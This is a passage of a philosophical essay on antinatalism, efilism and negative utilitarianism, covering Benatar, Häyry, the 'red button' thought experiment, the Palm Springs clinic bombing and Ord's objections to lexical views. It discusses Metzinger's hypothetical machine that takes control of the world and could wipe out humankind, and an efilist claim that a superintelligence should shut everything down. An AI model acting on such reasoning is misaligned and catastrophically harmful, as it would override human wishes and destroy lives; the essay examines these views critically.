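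The evidence is more persuasive as a case about risk. Trisel cited a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had experienced persistent pain in the previous year, and found it reassuring that 78% had not. Benatar replies that the study covered only one year, and that the chance over a lifetime must be much higher. He also cites an estimate that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting for weeks to years. He argues that almost everyone suffers at least one of severe pain, assault, serious disease and early death. He therefore compares having children to a kind of Russian roulette in which the children bear the risk. If the asymmetry argument succeeds, being born harms every child, but even if it fails, every child still faces a risk of serious harm.

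### Harm without consent

Other antinatalist arguments do not require lives to be bad on the whole. In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin distinguished between saving people from harm and giving a pure benefit to people who were not in trouble. A rescuer is justified in breaking an unconscious man's arm to save his life. But suppose a rich man wants to share his wealth with the inhabitants of a nearby island, who are already comfortably off. He cannot ask them, so he drops cubes of gold from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth a fortune, so the injured man may be better off overall. Shiffrin still thinks the donor wronged him by seriously injuring him, without his consent, for the sake of a pure benefit.

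Having a child is more like dropping the gold than the rescue. Existence doesn't save a possible child from any danger, and every life includes serious harms, at the very least death. Häyry and Sukenick summarise Shiffrin's point as a demand for prior consent that no future person could give, and they note that she is not necessarily an antinatalist herself. Her argument implies that parents need a justification for having a child, but other considerations might still provide one.

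One reply is that most people are glad to be alive and would have consented to being created if anyone could have asked them. But the injured islander may also be glad of the gold, and Shiffrin's verdict does not depend on whether he regrets what happened. A better reply is that the islander had a sound arm before the cube fell, whereas a child has no earlier condition for birth to make worse. Anyone who accepts Shiffrin's argument must therefore hold that pain and disability are harms even when they leave no one worse off than before. That is plausible for a child whose life is agony from the start, since almost everyone would say that creating the child harmed it. It is less clear that the ordinary troubles of a good life give a person grounds to object to having been created.

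Smilansky suggested that the risk of creating a life is reasonable because a person whose life goes very badly can almost always end it. Benatar calls this callous, because that person must choose between terrible suffering and ceasing to exist for ever, and must also think of the family and friends who would grieve. He says that although people take great risks with their own lives, a child has not chosen the risks its parents impose on it.

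Gerald Harrison reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that nobody can have a duty unless breaking it would wrong someone. Creating a person who will suffer creates a victim, but failing to create a happy person does not, so there is a duty not to cause the suffering and no opposing duty to create the happiness. Benatar likes the conclusion but asks why a duty should require a victim if it is broken, rather than a beneficiary if it is fulfilled. He suspects that his own asymmetry explains this.

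### The worst life a child might have

The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry argued in 2004 that prospective parents should look at the worst life their child might have. If they do not have a child, the value of its life is zero. If they do, its life may be very good or dreadful. A person who compares the worst possible result of each choice will therefore not have the child. Häyry and Sukenick restate the argument, saying that the mere risk of a bad life, which is always present though often low, makes having children irrational and immoral.

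Decision theorists call this rule maximin, because it selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It differs sharply from maximising expected value. Suppose that a child has a 99.9% chance of a life worth +100 and a 0.1% chance of a life worth −1,000. (The figures are invented.) The expected value is

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 99.9 − 1 = +98.9,

and a total utilitarian would see a strong reason to have the child. An exchange rate of 3 would lower the figure only to 96.9. On Häyry's rule the couple should not have the child, and this would remain true if the chance of the dreadful life were one in a billion. The argument turns on a tail risk, an outcome of low probability and extreme size, and the rule gives its low probability no weight. Benatar's Russian roulette argument differs in this respect, since he takes care to argue that terrible fates are not remote possibilities.

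Maximin seems hopeless as a general rule for living. A person who goes out to buy bread may be killed by a bus, but one who stays at home may die in a fire, so the rule does not clearly forbid going out. Procreation is unusual because refraining guarantees that the possible child will not suffer, which makes Häyry's use of the rule more defensible than most. But the guarantee covers only the child. A couple may suffer badly from childlessness, and an ageing society without young people may suffer more. If their worst outcomes also count, not having children is not a safe choice.

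### From one birth to a civilisation

Häyry's argument concerns one couple and one child. Applied to a whole civilisation, it changes in several ways. If each birth independently carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dreadful life, the chance of at least one such life among 10,000 births is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

A danger that is remote for each couple is thus almost a certainty for the society. Among ten billion births, about ten million people would have dreadful lives. A civilisation that continues to reproduce can be almost certain that some people will suffer terribly, so it needs a justification that doesn't rely on the chance that no one will.

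A hell-like future is a different kind of risk because a single cause, such as a lasting tyranny, would make almost all lives dreadful at once. If ten billion people face a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a future, the expected number of victims is ten million, the same as with the independent risks, but the actual number will be either zero or ten billion. The likelihood of such a cause cannot be inferred from how ordinary lives go, so the risk attached to a single birth cannot be used to estimate the risk of a hell-like future.

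When a couple has a child, the same person bears the risk of a bad life and stands to gain from a good one. In a civilisation, the people with dreadful lives do not receive the happiness of the others, so it is harder to say that anything has compensated them, which strengthens Shiffrin's objection.

On the other hand, a civilisation lacks the safe option that made Häyry's argument persuasive. A couple can ensure that a possible child never suffers by not having it, but if a civilisation stops reproducing, its existing members grow old with nobody to look after them, and wild animals continue to suffer. A person who applies maximin must compare the worst that could happen if the civilisation continues with the worst that could happen after it ends, which still includes suffering unless its end also removes every other source of suffering. The argument about one birth shows that future victims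 cannot count on compensation, but it does not by itself show that a civilisation should end.

Benatar's asymmetry applies more directly. If every life that contains any pain is a harm to the person who lives it, then a future with 10³² ordinary lives contains 10³² such harms, even if most of those people are happy. A total utilitarian would regard the same future as an immense good. On Benatar's view, a hell-like future would be far worse because it would harm each person more, but an antinatalist can object to both futures without predicting that the worse one will happen. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) points out that if people ought to choose the better outcome, then for the antinatalist extinction is obligatory and survival is wrong, even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. Visser (2018) used Benatar's arguments and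 one from Kant to argue against colonising space.

### Dying out and being killed off

Benatar favours extinction only if it happens because people stop reproducing, not because somebody kills them. His position depends on the distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. Somebody may think it better not to create a child who will lack a limb without thinking that a person who lacks a limb would be better off dead. Unlike possible people, people who exist usually have a strong interest in continuing to live, which only very great suffering would outweigh.

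Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that Benatar's antinatalism implies pro-mortalism, the view that it is usually better for those who already exist to cease existing. They reason that when a person dies, the absence of future pain is good, and the absence of future pleasure is not bad if nobody is left to miss it. Benatar replies that death deprives the living person of future pleasures, so cell 4 does not apply. Epicureans deny that death deprives anyone of anything, but if they are right, everyone, not only antinatalists, must accept that killing does not harm its victim.

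Their other, more troublesome argument is that if optimism makes people overrate their lives as badly as Benatar claims, their wish to go on living may be irrational too. Benatar answers that a person can overrate a life that is still worth continuing, and that the worst of its harms may be over or far in the future. He concedes that suicide is rational more often than most people believe. His position is consistent, but the more weight he puts on the quality-of-life argument, the fewer lives will be clearly worth continuing.

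### Beings that nobody chose to create

A duty not to procreate applies to those who can decide whether to create someone. This includes parents and farmers who breed animals, but nobody makes that decision for wild animals. A fish that lays thousands of eggs breaks no duty, even though most of its young soon die. Benatar's claim about value does extend to wild animals, and he wrote that it would be better if other species became extinct as well as humans. But his claim about conduct doesn't oblige anyone to make other species extinct, so the world could still be full of suffering even if every human had obeyed it.

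Antinatalists disagree about what to do. Häyry and Sukenick report that the German philosopher Karim Akerma advocates sterilising wild animals, while Häyry wants to end factory farming but does not call for wildlife extinction. Efilists concentrate on suffering but go further, and according to Häyry and Sukenick they ultimately aim to end all life, including life that cannot feel. An antinatalist concerned about astronomical suffering from natural causes needs an additional principle, such as a duty to prevent suffering whatever its cause.

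Artificial minds are a clearer case, because somebody would have to build the first ones. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Häyry and Sukenick describe his concern as being that thinking machines would probably be able to suffer. They add that serial production could create billions of suffering individuals, and that the process would be more like birth if machines could make more machines like themselves. The moratorium is temporary, and one need not be an antinatalist to support it. A total utilitarian who expected the first artificial minds to experience more suffering than enjoyment would have the same reason to wait.

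Some years earlier, Metzinger had described a thought experiment in which a highly intelligent and compassionate machine concludes that life is not worth starting, and that humans are too biased towards existence to see this or act on it. In Häyry and Sukenick's account, the machine has complete control of the world and could painlessly wipe out humankind, and perhaps other species too. If it followed Benatar, it could try to prevent births but would not be justified in killing, because a life that was not worth starting may be worth continuing. The machine might answer that the wish to continue is part of the same bias. Benatar's reply to McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett also applies here. He says that even an irrational wish to live has some weight in deciding what to do, just as an irrational fear of heights is a reason not to take the cable car up Table Mountain.

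## Efilism: why its holders want all sentient life to end

Efilists begin with wild animals, which a duty not to procreate does nothing to help. The name comes from "life" spelled backwards, and the view comes from Gary Mosher, an American who posts videos under the name Inmendham. Huertas García (2026), in *¿EFILismo o abiolismo?*, dates the movement to 2007, while Häyry and Sukenick date it to 2011, probably because the videos came first and the name later. Zero Contradictions, in *Efilism*, gives 2 September 2011 as the day Mosher coined the word, but this is a critic's draft encyclopedia article with a notice that it may be unreliable.

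Efilism has no founding book. Mosher has made more than four thousand videos for about 14,500 subscribers, and his followers have added websites and a wiki. He complained that earlier antinatalists knew too little biology. He wrote that they condemned "solely human procreation" and did not understand evolution or see that "the worst suffering occurs in nature".

### The argument

Efilists have not agreed on a list of premises, and their critics reconstruct the view differently. Huertas García finds three starting points: the universe has no designer, nobody consents to being born, and desire keeps every animal dissatisfied. The Wayward Axolotl (2017), a critical blog, starts instead from hedonism, the claim that pleasure and pain are the only ultimate sources of value, and altruism. The strongest version that one can build from these accounts and the efilists' own writings is this:

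1. Suffering is what matters morally, whoever suffers.
2. Non-human animals, most of them wild, bear most of it.
3. No pleasure justifies it.
4. It will continue for as long as there are beings that can feel.
5. Humans are the only animals able to understand this and act on it, so the responsibility for ending it is theirs.

It follows that humans should bring sentient life to an end. Mosher called this giving life on Earth a "graceful exit strategy".

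The argument does not depend on the claim that the universe has no designer because, as Huertas García points out, a creator might have had a purpose that was not worth the pain. The claim about consent damages the argument. No animal can agree to be sterilised or killed, so if it is wrong to do anything serious to a being without its consent, it is wrong to carry out the efilist programme.

The second premise is plausible as a claim about numbers. Magnus Vinding estimates that more than 99% of sentient beings live in the wild. An activist for the Pro Extinction Movement, a separate group founded in 2024, claims in *Extinctionism* that over 99.9% of humans and animals suffer and die before adulthood. A similar death rate must hold for species that lay thousands of eggs, because in a stable population only about two of a pair's young survive to breed. But a count of early deaths does not measure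 suffering, since many of these animals die within hours of hatching and nobody knows how much a newly hatched fish can feel.

Efilists defend the third premise with a theory of desire. Mosher compares living to addiction because the brain makes an animal uneasy until it eats or mates, then rewards it with relief. If pleasure is only this relief, life does no more than repair damage it has caused. Efilism Wiki, which is written anonymously, concludes that needing pleasure "is a problem, not a benefit or solution". The theory explains a thirsty animal's pleasure in drinking quite well, but it explains the pleasure of an unexpected joke badly, since the person who laughs was not missing anything beforehand.

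Efilists can also argue that the victims and the beneficiaries are different beings. The activist asks how many may suffer terribly so that others can enjoy themselves, and complains that defenders of life never give a number. Total utilitarians do give one, an exchange rate of 1 between pleasure and suffering, but most people have no answer. The same activist accepts causing some suffering to end a larger amount, and adds that "the maths works out". That calculation adds up the pains of different victims, so the activist must be objecting to including pleasure in the sum, not to summing across individuals.

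The fourth premise explains why efilists are not satisfied with veganism or human extinction. The wiki's contributors support both, but argue that human wrongdoing goes back less than 100,000 years, while animals have suffered for more than 540 million. Plants and bacteria matter too, because animals that feel could evolve from them again. Huertas García cites the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, which destroyed between 81% and 96% of species, yet animals with a greater capacity to suffer evolved later.

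David Pearce, a negative utilitarian who describes himself as a soft antinatalist, rejects this premise. He thinks humanity will never choose to die out, and proposes using gene editing to remove the capacity for suffering while preserving and even increasing the capacity for joy. Häyry and Sukenick mock the proposal as a relic of 1990s technological optimism. Efilists can hardly dismiss it for that reason, since no one knows how to end all sentient life either.

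### The red button

Efilists often test people with a thought experiment in which pressing a red button makes life disappear. In some versions only humans vanish, and in others all sentient beings, everything alive, the planet or the universe. In the simplest version it happens instantly and painlessly. Philosophers have used a similar case as an objection to negative utilitarianism, but efilists think pressing the button is the right choice.

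People can press the button for different reasons. A total utilitarian who was certain that the future would contain more suffering than happiness would press it, but would change their mind if they came to expect the opposite. Someone who holds the third premise would press it even if a billion blissful lives depended on a single miserable one.

The button also kills people who want to live, which gives antinatalists like Benatar a reason not to press it. Häyry and Sukenick explain some of this reluctance with the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a good and a bad result only if, among other conditions, the bad result is not the means to the good one. A doctor may give a dying patient pain relief that will also shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to stop the pain. If everyone stopped having children, humanity would die out without anyone being killed.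 The button would stop suffering by killing everyone. Häyry and Sukenick call this "antinatalism by extinction", while the reluctant antinatalists prefer "extinction by antinatalism".

Accepting the button does not commit anyone to a real attempt, because the thought experiment stipulates that the button works and hurts nobody. Matti Häyry has written that he would probably press it but cannot tell anyone so, since that might encourage people to build their own devices, which would go wrong and cause needless suffering. He would justify pressing it by saying that nobody would be left to complain, but admits that this is a poor justification if one takes other beings' wishes seriously. He would not press a second, blue button that permanently ended human fertility, because he thinks the slow decline would only allow more futile suffering, though some antinatalists might find it gentler than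 the red one.

### Where efilism fits among antinatalisms

Häyry first sorts antinatalist views by whether they accept human extinction. Some do not; one could hold, for example, that people should stop having children but use medicine to live as long as they like. For views that do accept extinction, he asks whether they extend it to other species, and the answer depends largely on the underlying theory of value. The last row of the table comes from his work with Sukenick.

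| Theory of value | Why creating new beings is wrong | Whose extinction it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentric: human dignity or human welfare matters most | It uses children as means, or gives them bad lives | Humans |
| Biocentric: all life has positive value | More humans threaten other species | Humans, so that other species can thrive |
| Sentiocentric: suffering is what matters | It creates beings who suffer and who make others suffer | All sentient beings, and perhaps other life from which they could evolve |
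| Reversed biocentric: all life has negative value | It continues something bad | All life |

Häyry and Sukenick say that efilists consider life horrible in itself, not just dangerous because of what it may become. Sukenick is an efilist, so the description carries some weight. Efilism Wiki, however, says that efilism is "not opposed to life" and that recognising how precious life is gives one even more reason not to create it. It objects to bacteria on the grounds that a sentient animal might one day descend from them.

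The wiki's version is easier to defend. If suffering is the reason for ending life, there is no reason to destroy a planet that could never hold anything but moss. Huertas García sees the same difficulty but responds by including all life. He bases his view, which he calls "abiolism", on the capacity to undergo any harm, felt or unfelt, so a bacterium burst by a virus counts as a victim. This covers all life consistently, but only by dropping the idea that victims feel what happens to them, which gave efilism its moral force.

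### The charge of hubris

Other antinatalists have been among efilism's fiercest opponents. In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), the philosopher Patricia MacCormack welcomes human extinction because it would free other animals from us. She credits efilists with promoting antinatalism and often veganism, but she considers it hubris to claim that non-human life should end too, and doubts that humans have any right to bring that about. She observes that people who manage wild animals now usually kill them to correct an imbalance that people caused. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, also speaks of human hubris. MacCormack mistakenly calls Benatar an "efilist philosopher", though he too makes the charge of hubris. He sees nothing in the human record to suggest that we are great mitigators of suffering.

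MacCormack objects mainly that nobody has the right to end all sentient life, while Benatar doubts that humans could do it competently. A perfect button would answer Benatar, since it could not be misused or fail halfway, but it would not give anyone the right to press it. In the real world, Benatar's objection is the harder one for efilists because it doesn't depend on rejecting their values. Someone who accepts all five premises still has to ask whether humans, who invented factory farming, would try to end sentient life without making things worse.

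Sukenick replies that the critics would also interfere with animals. MacCormack would sterilise farmed animals before humans disappear, and Knight would phase out domestic animals, including pets. None of these animals would have consented. The reply shows that a strict rule against interference is hard to keep, but the cases aren't equivalent. Farmers already control when cows breed, so ending the breeding would give up some of that control, whereas sterilising every wild animal would extend human control over the whole planet.

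The wiki's contributors argue more bluntly, asking antinatalists who reject efilism whether the appearance of DNA-based life was an error. They accuse those who say no of being natalists at heart, and tell those who say yes but offer no remedy that they have no counter-argument. This is a false choice, because antinatalists can call it an error, have no remedy and still reject efilism, just as a doctor with no cure for a disease can refuse a treatment that kills the patient.

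Benatar has left the question partly open. He has said that if one takes antinatalism as a claim about value, one might call breeding in the wild worth preventing, unless there is a strong enough reason not to interfere. He thinks humanity's record could be such a reason.

### Voluntary extinction and the last guinea pig

Häyry has tried to find a position between the two camps, which he calls voluntarily extinctionist antinatalism. He bases it on two feelings. "Copathy" is the sense of being one with all sentient beings and not wanting to make their lot worse. "Dissense" is the recognition that others have directions of their own, on which he should not impose his ideas. He would be pleased if humanity died out, but only by free and informed choice, so he allows rational persuasion and rules out coercion and manipulation. He would also stop breeding farm animals, which could not agree to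 this but have not agreed to being bred either. He thinks we should know far more about the means and effects of lowering wild animals' birth rates before doing anything.

An efilist will say that this abandons most of the victims. If humans voluntarily go extinct, the one species that could have helped wild animals is gone. Häyry's caution is reasonable while nobody knows what would help, but someone who shares his wish to reduce suffering cannot treat it as permanent, because people might learn what would help.

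He also devised a case that isolates the question of killing. You are the last human alive, and you are dying. Your companion, Marzipan, is the last guinea pig. She is healthy and could live for some time, but without your care her life would become miserable. You can end her life painlessly before you die, and the question is whether you should.

Häyry expected Benatar to say yes, partly because Benatar thinks abortion is morally required before a fetus becomes sentient, which he puts at about 28 to 30 weeks of pregnancy, but Benatar did not. He said it would be right to end Marzipan's life if she were suffering unspeakably now, but the case is harder because she has a good stretch of normal life ahead before the suffering begins. In his view, a being that already exists has at least a rudimentary interest in continuing to exist. Before sentience there is nobody to have that interest, so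 his view of abortion does not apply to Marzipan. He added that the case has nothing to do with antinatalism in particular.

He is right about that, because Marzipan will have no young either way. The example also leaves out grieving relatives and effects on society, so only her future misery and her interest in living remain. If that interest makes even a painless death doubtful when misery is certain to follow, the red button is far harder to justify, because it would also kill billions of beings whose lives may go well. An efilist who gives such interests no weight will find the answer easy. But someone who would end Marzipan's life need not press the button, since their reason may be that she is certain to suffer and has no one to look after her.

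### The Palm Springs attack

On 17 May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Hernandez (2025), in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*, reported that four other people were injured and that investigators believed the bomber was the only person killed. The clinic had no patients that day, and the FBI said that all the embryos were saved, according to KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation*.

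The FBI identified the attacker as Guy Edward Bartkus, 25. Officials called the bombing terrorism and said he had chosen the clinic deliberately. PBS reported that they thought his writings seemed antinatalist. According to the FBI's summary, as reported by the security organisation ASIS, he wrote that procreation only exposes more people to future suffering and death. *Suspect in Palm Springs Bombing Died in Blast, Officials Say* (2025) quotes the authorities as saying that he had "nihilistic ideations". That phrase is misleading if it means he thought nothing mattered. Huertas García quotes a manifesto in which Bartkus hoped efilism would win, and a recording in which he argued that nobody consents to birth.

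Bartkus was also a pro-mortalist. He claimed that since everyone dies anyway, the victim's parents are responsible for a killing, not the killer. But killing someone now still harms them, even though they would have died some day. Huertas García adds that Bartkus, who demanded consent for birth, had not asked for consent from the people he attacked.

Mosher, whom Bartkus had named as an influence, quickly condemned the bombing. According to Zero Contradictions, he called it a "dumbass act of violence" in a video and complained that it could damage the movement, but he also warned that the "end game" would require some unpleasant activity. Four days after the attack, Reddit banned its efilism forum, which had over 10,000 members. Many antinatalists had broken with efilists well before the bombing. Their 2021 open letter collected statements by Mosher and other efilists that seemed to justify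 violence. Huertas García finds a milder tone on Mosher's website, where Mosher writes that "destroying all life" is the wrong way to look at efilism, but he cannot tell whether Mosher wrote this before or after the bombing.

Sukenick has called for separating horrific philosophical conclusions from what anyone should do. Efilists have a good reason to keep the two separate, since an attack of this kind adds pain and fear and does nothing to end suffering in nature. But this reason holds only if violence is useless. Benatar's objection to killing applies even when the killing would achieve something, because the victim's interest in living still counts against it.

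### Probability and bare possibility

Efilists support their claims about the future in different ways, and Mosher argues from the past. He describes evolution as four billion years of slaughter and writes that "great amounts of suffering will continue to occur" if people who understand the problem do nothing. Animals have eaten one another, starved and carried parasites for hundreds of millions of years, and will very probably go on doing so as long as ecosystems exist. This is a reason to expect suffering on Earth to continue, but it is little evidence about whether anyone will create suffering on an astronomical scale, which would take something new, such as the spread of life to other planets.

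Other statements do not depend on any forecast. The wiki's contributors write that every sentient system carries a "liability for catastrophic error". They consider even a machine that produced pure ecstasy unsound, because nobody could guarantee that it would never turn into something that felt very different for an extremely long time. The Pro Extinction Movement's activist likewise says that even in a world with no suffering, extinctionists would put potential victims first as long as there was some risk, "no matter how unlikely", because the suffering is "potentially unlimited".

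This argument rests on the mere possibility of a relapse, so evidence that one is unlikely does not refute it. If Pearce's programme succeeded and the chance of a relapse fell to one in a trillion, Mosher's forecast would be refuted, but the activist's conclusion would stand. The wiki's contributors allow only one exception, for a superintelligent machine that could make itself permanently failsafe. If the machine could not do this, they think it should shut everything down, including itself.

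But extinction cannot meet that standard. Life might evolve again on Earth, or already exist elsewhere, and nobody would be left to intervene. (Whether extinction would reduce suffering is a separate question.) Some extinctionists accept this and conclude that humanity should survive for now. The activist wants a "strong and healthy Humanity" that would abolish the suffering of animals and of any life in space before abolishing its own. Eulogies for Everyone's *Two Ways of Wanting the Future to Be Empty* (2026) reports that the Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka has likewise argued that an antinatalism concerned with all sentient beings creates an obligation to survive.

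A humanity able to end life on other planets would also be able to spread suffering to them. An efilist therefore has to choose between early human extinction, which would leave humans unable to end any other sentient life, and long-term survival with powers that humans could use to do terrible harm. Unlimited suffering is possible either way, so the efilist has to estimate how likely it is in each case.

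## Suffering-focused ethics: how much happiness can make up for suffering

Efilists hold that no pleasure justifies suffering. Some suffering-focused thinkers agree, while others believe that enough happiness can make up for any suffering, or for all but the worst. The best-known suffering-focused views are forms of negative utilitarianism. They trace back to a remark in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain, and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for everyone. R. N. Smart named the idea in 1958, when he objected that it would favour destroying the world. Popper replied that he had meant it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and never as a complete theory of right action.

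### The variants, and one case to compare them

Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) sorts these views by the weight they give to happiness. In the absolute form, only suffering counts. In the lexical form, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can make up for any suffering. The lexical-threshold form applies this rule only to suffering beyond a certain threshold. In the weak form, happiness can make up for any suffering, but it takes more than one unit of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. A further group of views treats happiness as the absence of suffering, which leaves nothing positive to weigh against suffering.

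Suppose one person is tortured for an hour, and as a result N other people, who were already content, each enjoy an hour of mild pleasure. The torture counts as 10,000 units of suffering and each hour of pleasure as one unit of happiness (both figures are invented). In the table, S is the total suffering in an outcome, H is the total happiness, and k is the exchange rate.

| View | How it ranks outcomes | When the pleasure makes up for the torture |
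|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, for comparison | By H − S | When N exceeds 10,000 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | By H − kS, with k above 1 | When N exceeds 10,000 × k, which is 100,000 if k is 10 |
| Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism | First by less suffering beyond the threshold, then by H − S or H − kS for the rest | Never, if an hour of torture is beyond the threshold |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | First by smaller S, with H to break ties | Never |
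| Absolute negative utilitarianism | By −S alone | Never |
| Happiness as the absence of suffering | By −D, where D is everything that disturbs or frustrates anyone | Only if the pleasure relieves enough discomfort |

The two lexical views differ if the torture is replaced with a toothache, which presumably falls below the threshold, so that enough pleasure could make up for it on the threshold view. If the torture will happen whatever anyone does, the pleasure improves the outcome on the lexical view but makes no difference on the absolute view. Ord also allows for a weak view whose exchange rate rises with the intensity of the pain. If the rate were 2 for a headache and 1,000 for torture, it would take the pleasure of ten million people to make up for the torture.

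If the N people instead start out slightly bored, the hour relieves a mild discomfort. Anyone who adds up suffering, as absolute negative utilitarians do, must then approve of the torture once N is large enough, because the combined boredom exceeds 10,000 units. So someone can refuse to accept torture in exchange for pleasure and still have to accept it in exchange for relief from boredom. Rejecting both trades requires a further rule, that no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as one case of extreme suffering.

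All these rules rank outcomes, but Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to suffering-focused ethics also describes views that govern conduct. In 1979 Ohlsson proposed a Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs, which forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this requires someone else to die, suffer unbearably or be degraded. The principle rules out arranging the torture, whatever N is, but a person could accept it without an opinion on which of two distant worlds is better. Other thinkers combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy, or emphasise virtues such as compassion, or give suffering priority only in politics.

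Some total utilitarians have similar practical priorities because relieving misery usually adds more to the total than making contented people happier. Ord thinks this best accounts for the intuitions that attract people to negative utilitarianism.

### The case for giving suffering priority

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is enduring torturous suffering that they could relieve at no risk to themselves. Hardly anyone would think another errand more important than helping. Few people would also defend accepting his next offer, a hundred dollars in exchange for a stranger suffering the worst imaginable torture for an hour. Yet refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture has practically the same result. Vinding attributes the difference in our reactions to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm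 people allow more leniently than harm they cause.

A total utilitarian can agree with Vinding about both bargains, because each sets torture against a trivial gain. His larger example is more divisive. He imagines a future population of 10³², of whom 99.999999% live extremely happy lives and the remaining 10²⁴ live lives full of extreme suffering. If a happy life contains as much happiness as a miserable one contains suffering, there are a hundred million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and even someone with an exchange rate of a million should welcome this future. Vinding argues that an exchange rate that seems very cautious on Earth could still permit more torture than could fit on Earth.

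Knutsson and Vinding argue that happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering, partly by appealing to the victims' own judgement. A person in unbearable pain may reject the idea that any good elsewhere could make the pain acceptable, and an animal or a person in too much distress to think cannot accept that idea either. They also argue that only suffering creates emergencies. It seems perfectly all right to leave a contented person without a more intense pleasure, but leaving someone in agony is a grave failure with a victim.

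Ord thinks that such comparisons mix relieving suffering with helping the worse off. To separate them, he imagines a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person may be giving priority to the worst off, which is compatible with treating happiness and suffering alike. The test is good but hard to apply, because giving happiness to a wretched person usually also relieves some misery.

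The victim's judgement is a stronger argument, but it isn't decisive. Someone who refuses every bargain during an operation without anaesthetic may be glad a year later that the surgeon continued, and it isn't obvious why the earlier judgement should count for more. Most people also wouldn't let a person in ecstasy decide how much suffering the ecstasy was worth. The argument is most persuasive when the victim never recovers and never gains anything, as in a hell-like future.

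Many people also feel that it is wrong to gain pleasure through another's agony. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Jamie Mayerfeld, a philosopher who defends an asymmetry between suffering and happiness, treats a similar case by William James as evidence that some suffering is too bad for bliss to outweigh. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) disagrees. He argues that leaving does the child no good, so those who leave must be refusing to take part in a wrong rather than trying to improve the outcome. He then imagines that the child is in a far-off country and that the city's happiness does not come from the child's misery, but that rescuing the child would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the happiness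 is insufficient to justify letting the suffering continue, though Mayerfeld keeps his intuition after a similar change. The Omelas story therefore supports a principle like Ohlsson's better than it supports a lexical ranking of outcomes.

Knutsson and Vinding's most radical argument is that empty space, which total utilitarians see as a waste, is peaceful and without flaws. They find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, so a life can be more or less flawed but cannot be better than flawless. Benatar's view is less radical, because he accepts that pleasure is good for those who exist. Knutsson and Vinding accept that people feel excitement and amusement, but deny that these feelings are a positive counterpart to suffering. They need not claim, as Mosher does, that every pleasure is relief from a craving. Their argument implies that a life of undisturbed dullness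 is as good as a life of undisturbed joy, but they say their other arguments do not depend on this one.

### A chain of slightly milder pains

The main objection to lexical views begins with a series of pains that runs from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. Suppose there are fifty steps, and at each step one pain is no worse than two of the next milder pain. One agony is then no worse than 2⁵⁰ pinpricks, or about 10¹⁵. Ord finds it hard to deny that a happy year makes up for a pinprick. If so, about 10¹⁵ happy years make up for the agony. More steps, or a larger multiple than two, would raise the number, but it would still be finite.

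Anyone who believes in a lexical threshold must reject a step in the chain somewhere. They could say that a barely noticeable increase in intensity makes a pain infinitely worse, that adding one pinprick to a large number of others makes the total infinitely worse, or that beyond some point no further amount of happiness makes the world even slightly better. Ord finds all of these very unintuitive, but he concedes that somebody might accept one of them if they had to.

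Some defenders place the threshold at the point where the victim would not, at that moment, agree to continue the suffering for the sake of anything in the future. Two pains on either side of this line may feel almost the same, but the line is not arbitrary, because the victim's attitude to them differs. It is less clear that this difference can justify giving infinitely more weight to the pain beyond the line. For example, two people may have practically the same toothache, and the more stubborn one may go on agreeing to it for a minute longer.

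Another possibility is that each additional mild pain adds less badness than the one before. Suppose that a second pain of the same kind adds half as much badness as the first, a third adds a quarter, and so on. The total then stays below twice the badness of a single pain, however many people have it. Suppose also that each pain in the chain is 90% as bad as the one above it. Two or more pains at one level can then be worse than a single pain at the level above, so no pain is infinitely worse than the one just below it. But no number of pains seven levels down is as bad as one pain at the top, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48 and twice that is still less than 1.

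This avoids the sharp break but is a poor solution for anyone concerned about astronomical suffering. If torture adds up in the same way, the tenth victim counts for only 1/512 as much as the first, and torturing people throughout the universe is barely worse than torturing a roomful of them. Defenders could let severe pains add up without limit and cap only mild ones, but the chain would then contain a last pain with no cap, and the break would return.

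Opponents of lexical views also suspect that the intuition behind them comes from scope neglect, the tendency to disregard how many beings a problem affects. Ord says he feels much the same about a million people suffering as about a billion, so he distrusts his reactions to such comparisons. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, answers that people neglect intensity as well. Somebody who cannot picture a trillion pinpricks cannot picture the worst torture either, and correcting only one of these failures would bias the comparison. That weakens the charge of bias, but the chain argument doesn't require picturing large numbers, only making many small comparisons that are each easy to imagine.

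Strict lexical and absolute negative utilitarians can deny that a happy year makes up for a pinprick. Johan Gustafsson has argued that if tiny pleasures match pinpricks in intensity, they must outweigh them, and that anyone who doubts this is imagining pleasures that are too faint. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*, Vinding objects that this assumes total utilitarianism, since a negative utilitarian could just as easily define matching intensity so that the pain always outweighs the pleasure. He is right that the definition doesn't settle whether happiness can make up for a pinprick. But denying that it can requires giving even pinpricks priority over happiness, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

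### Ord's other arguments and the replies

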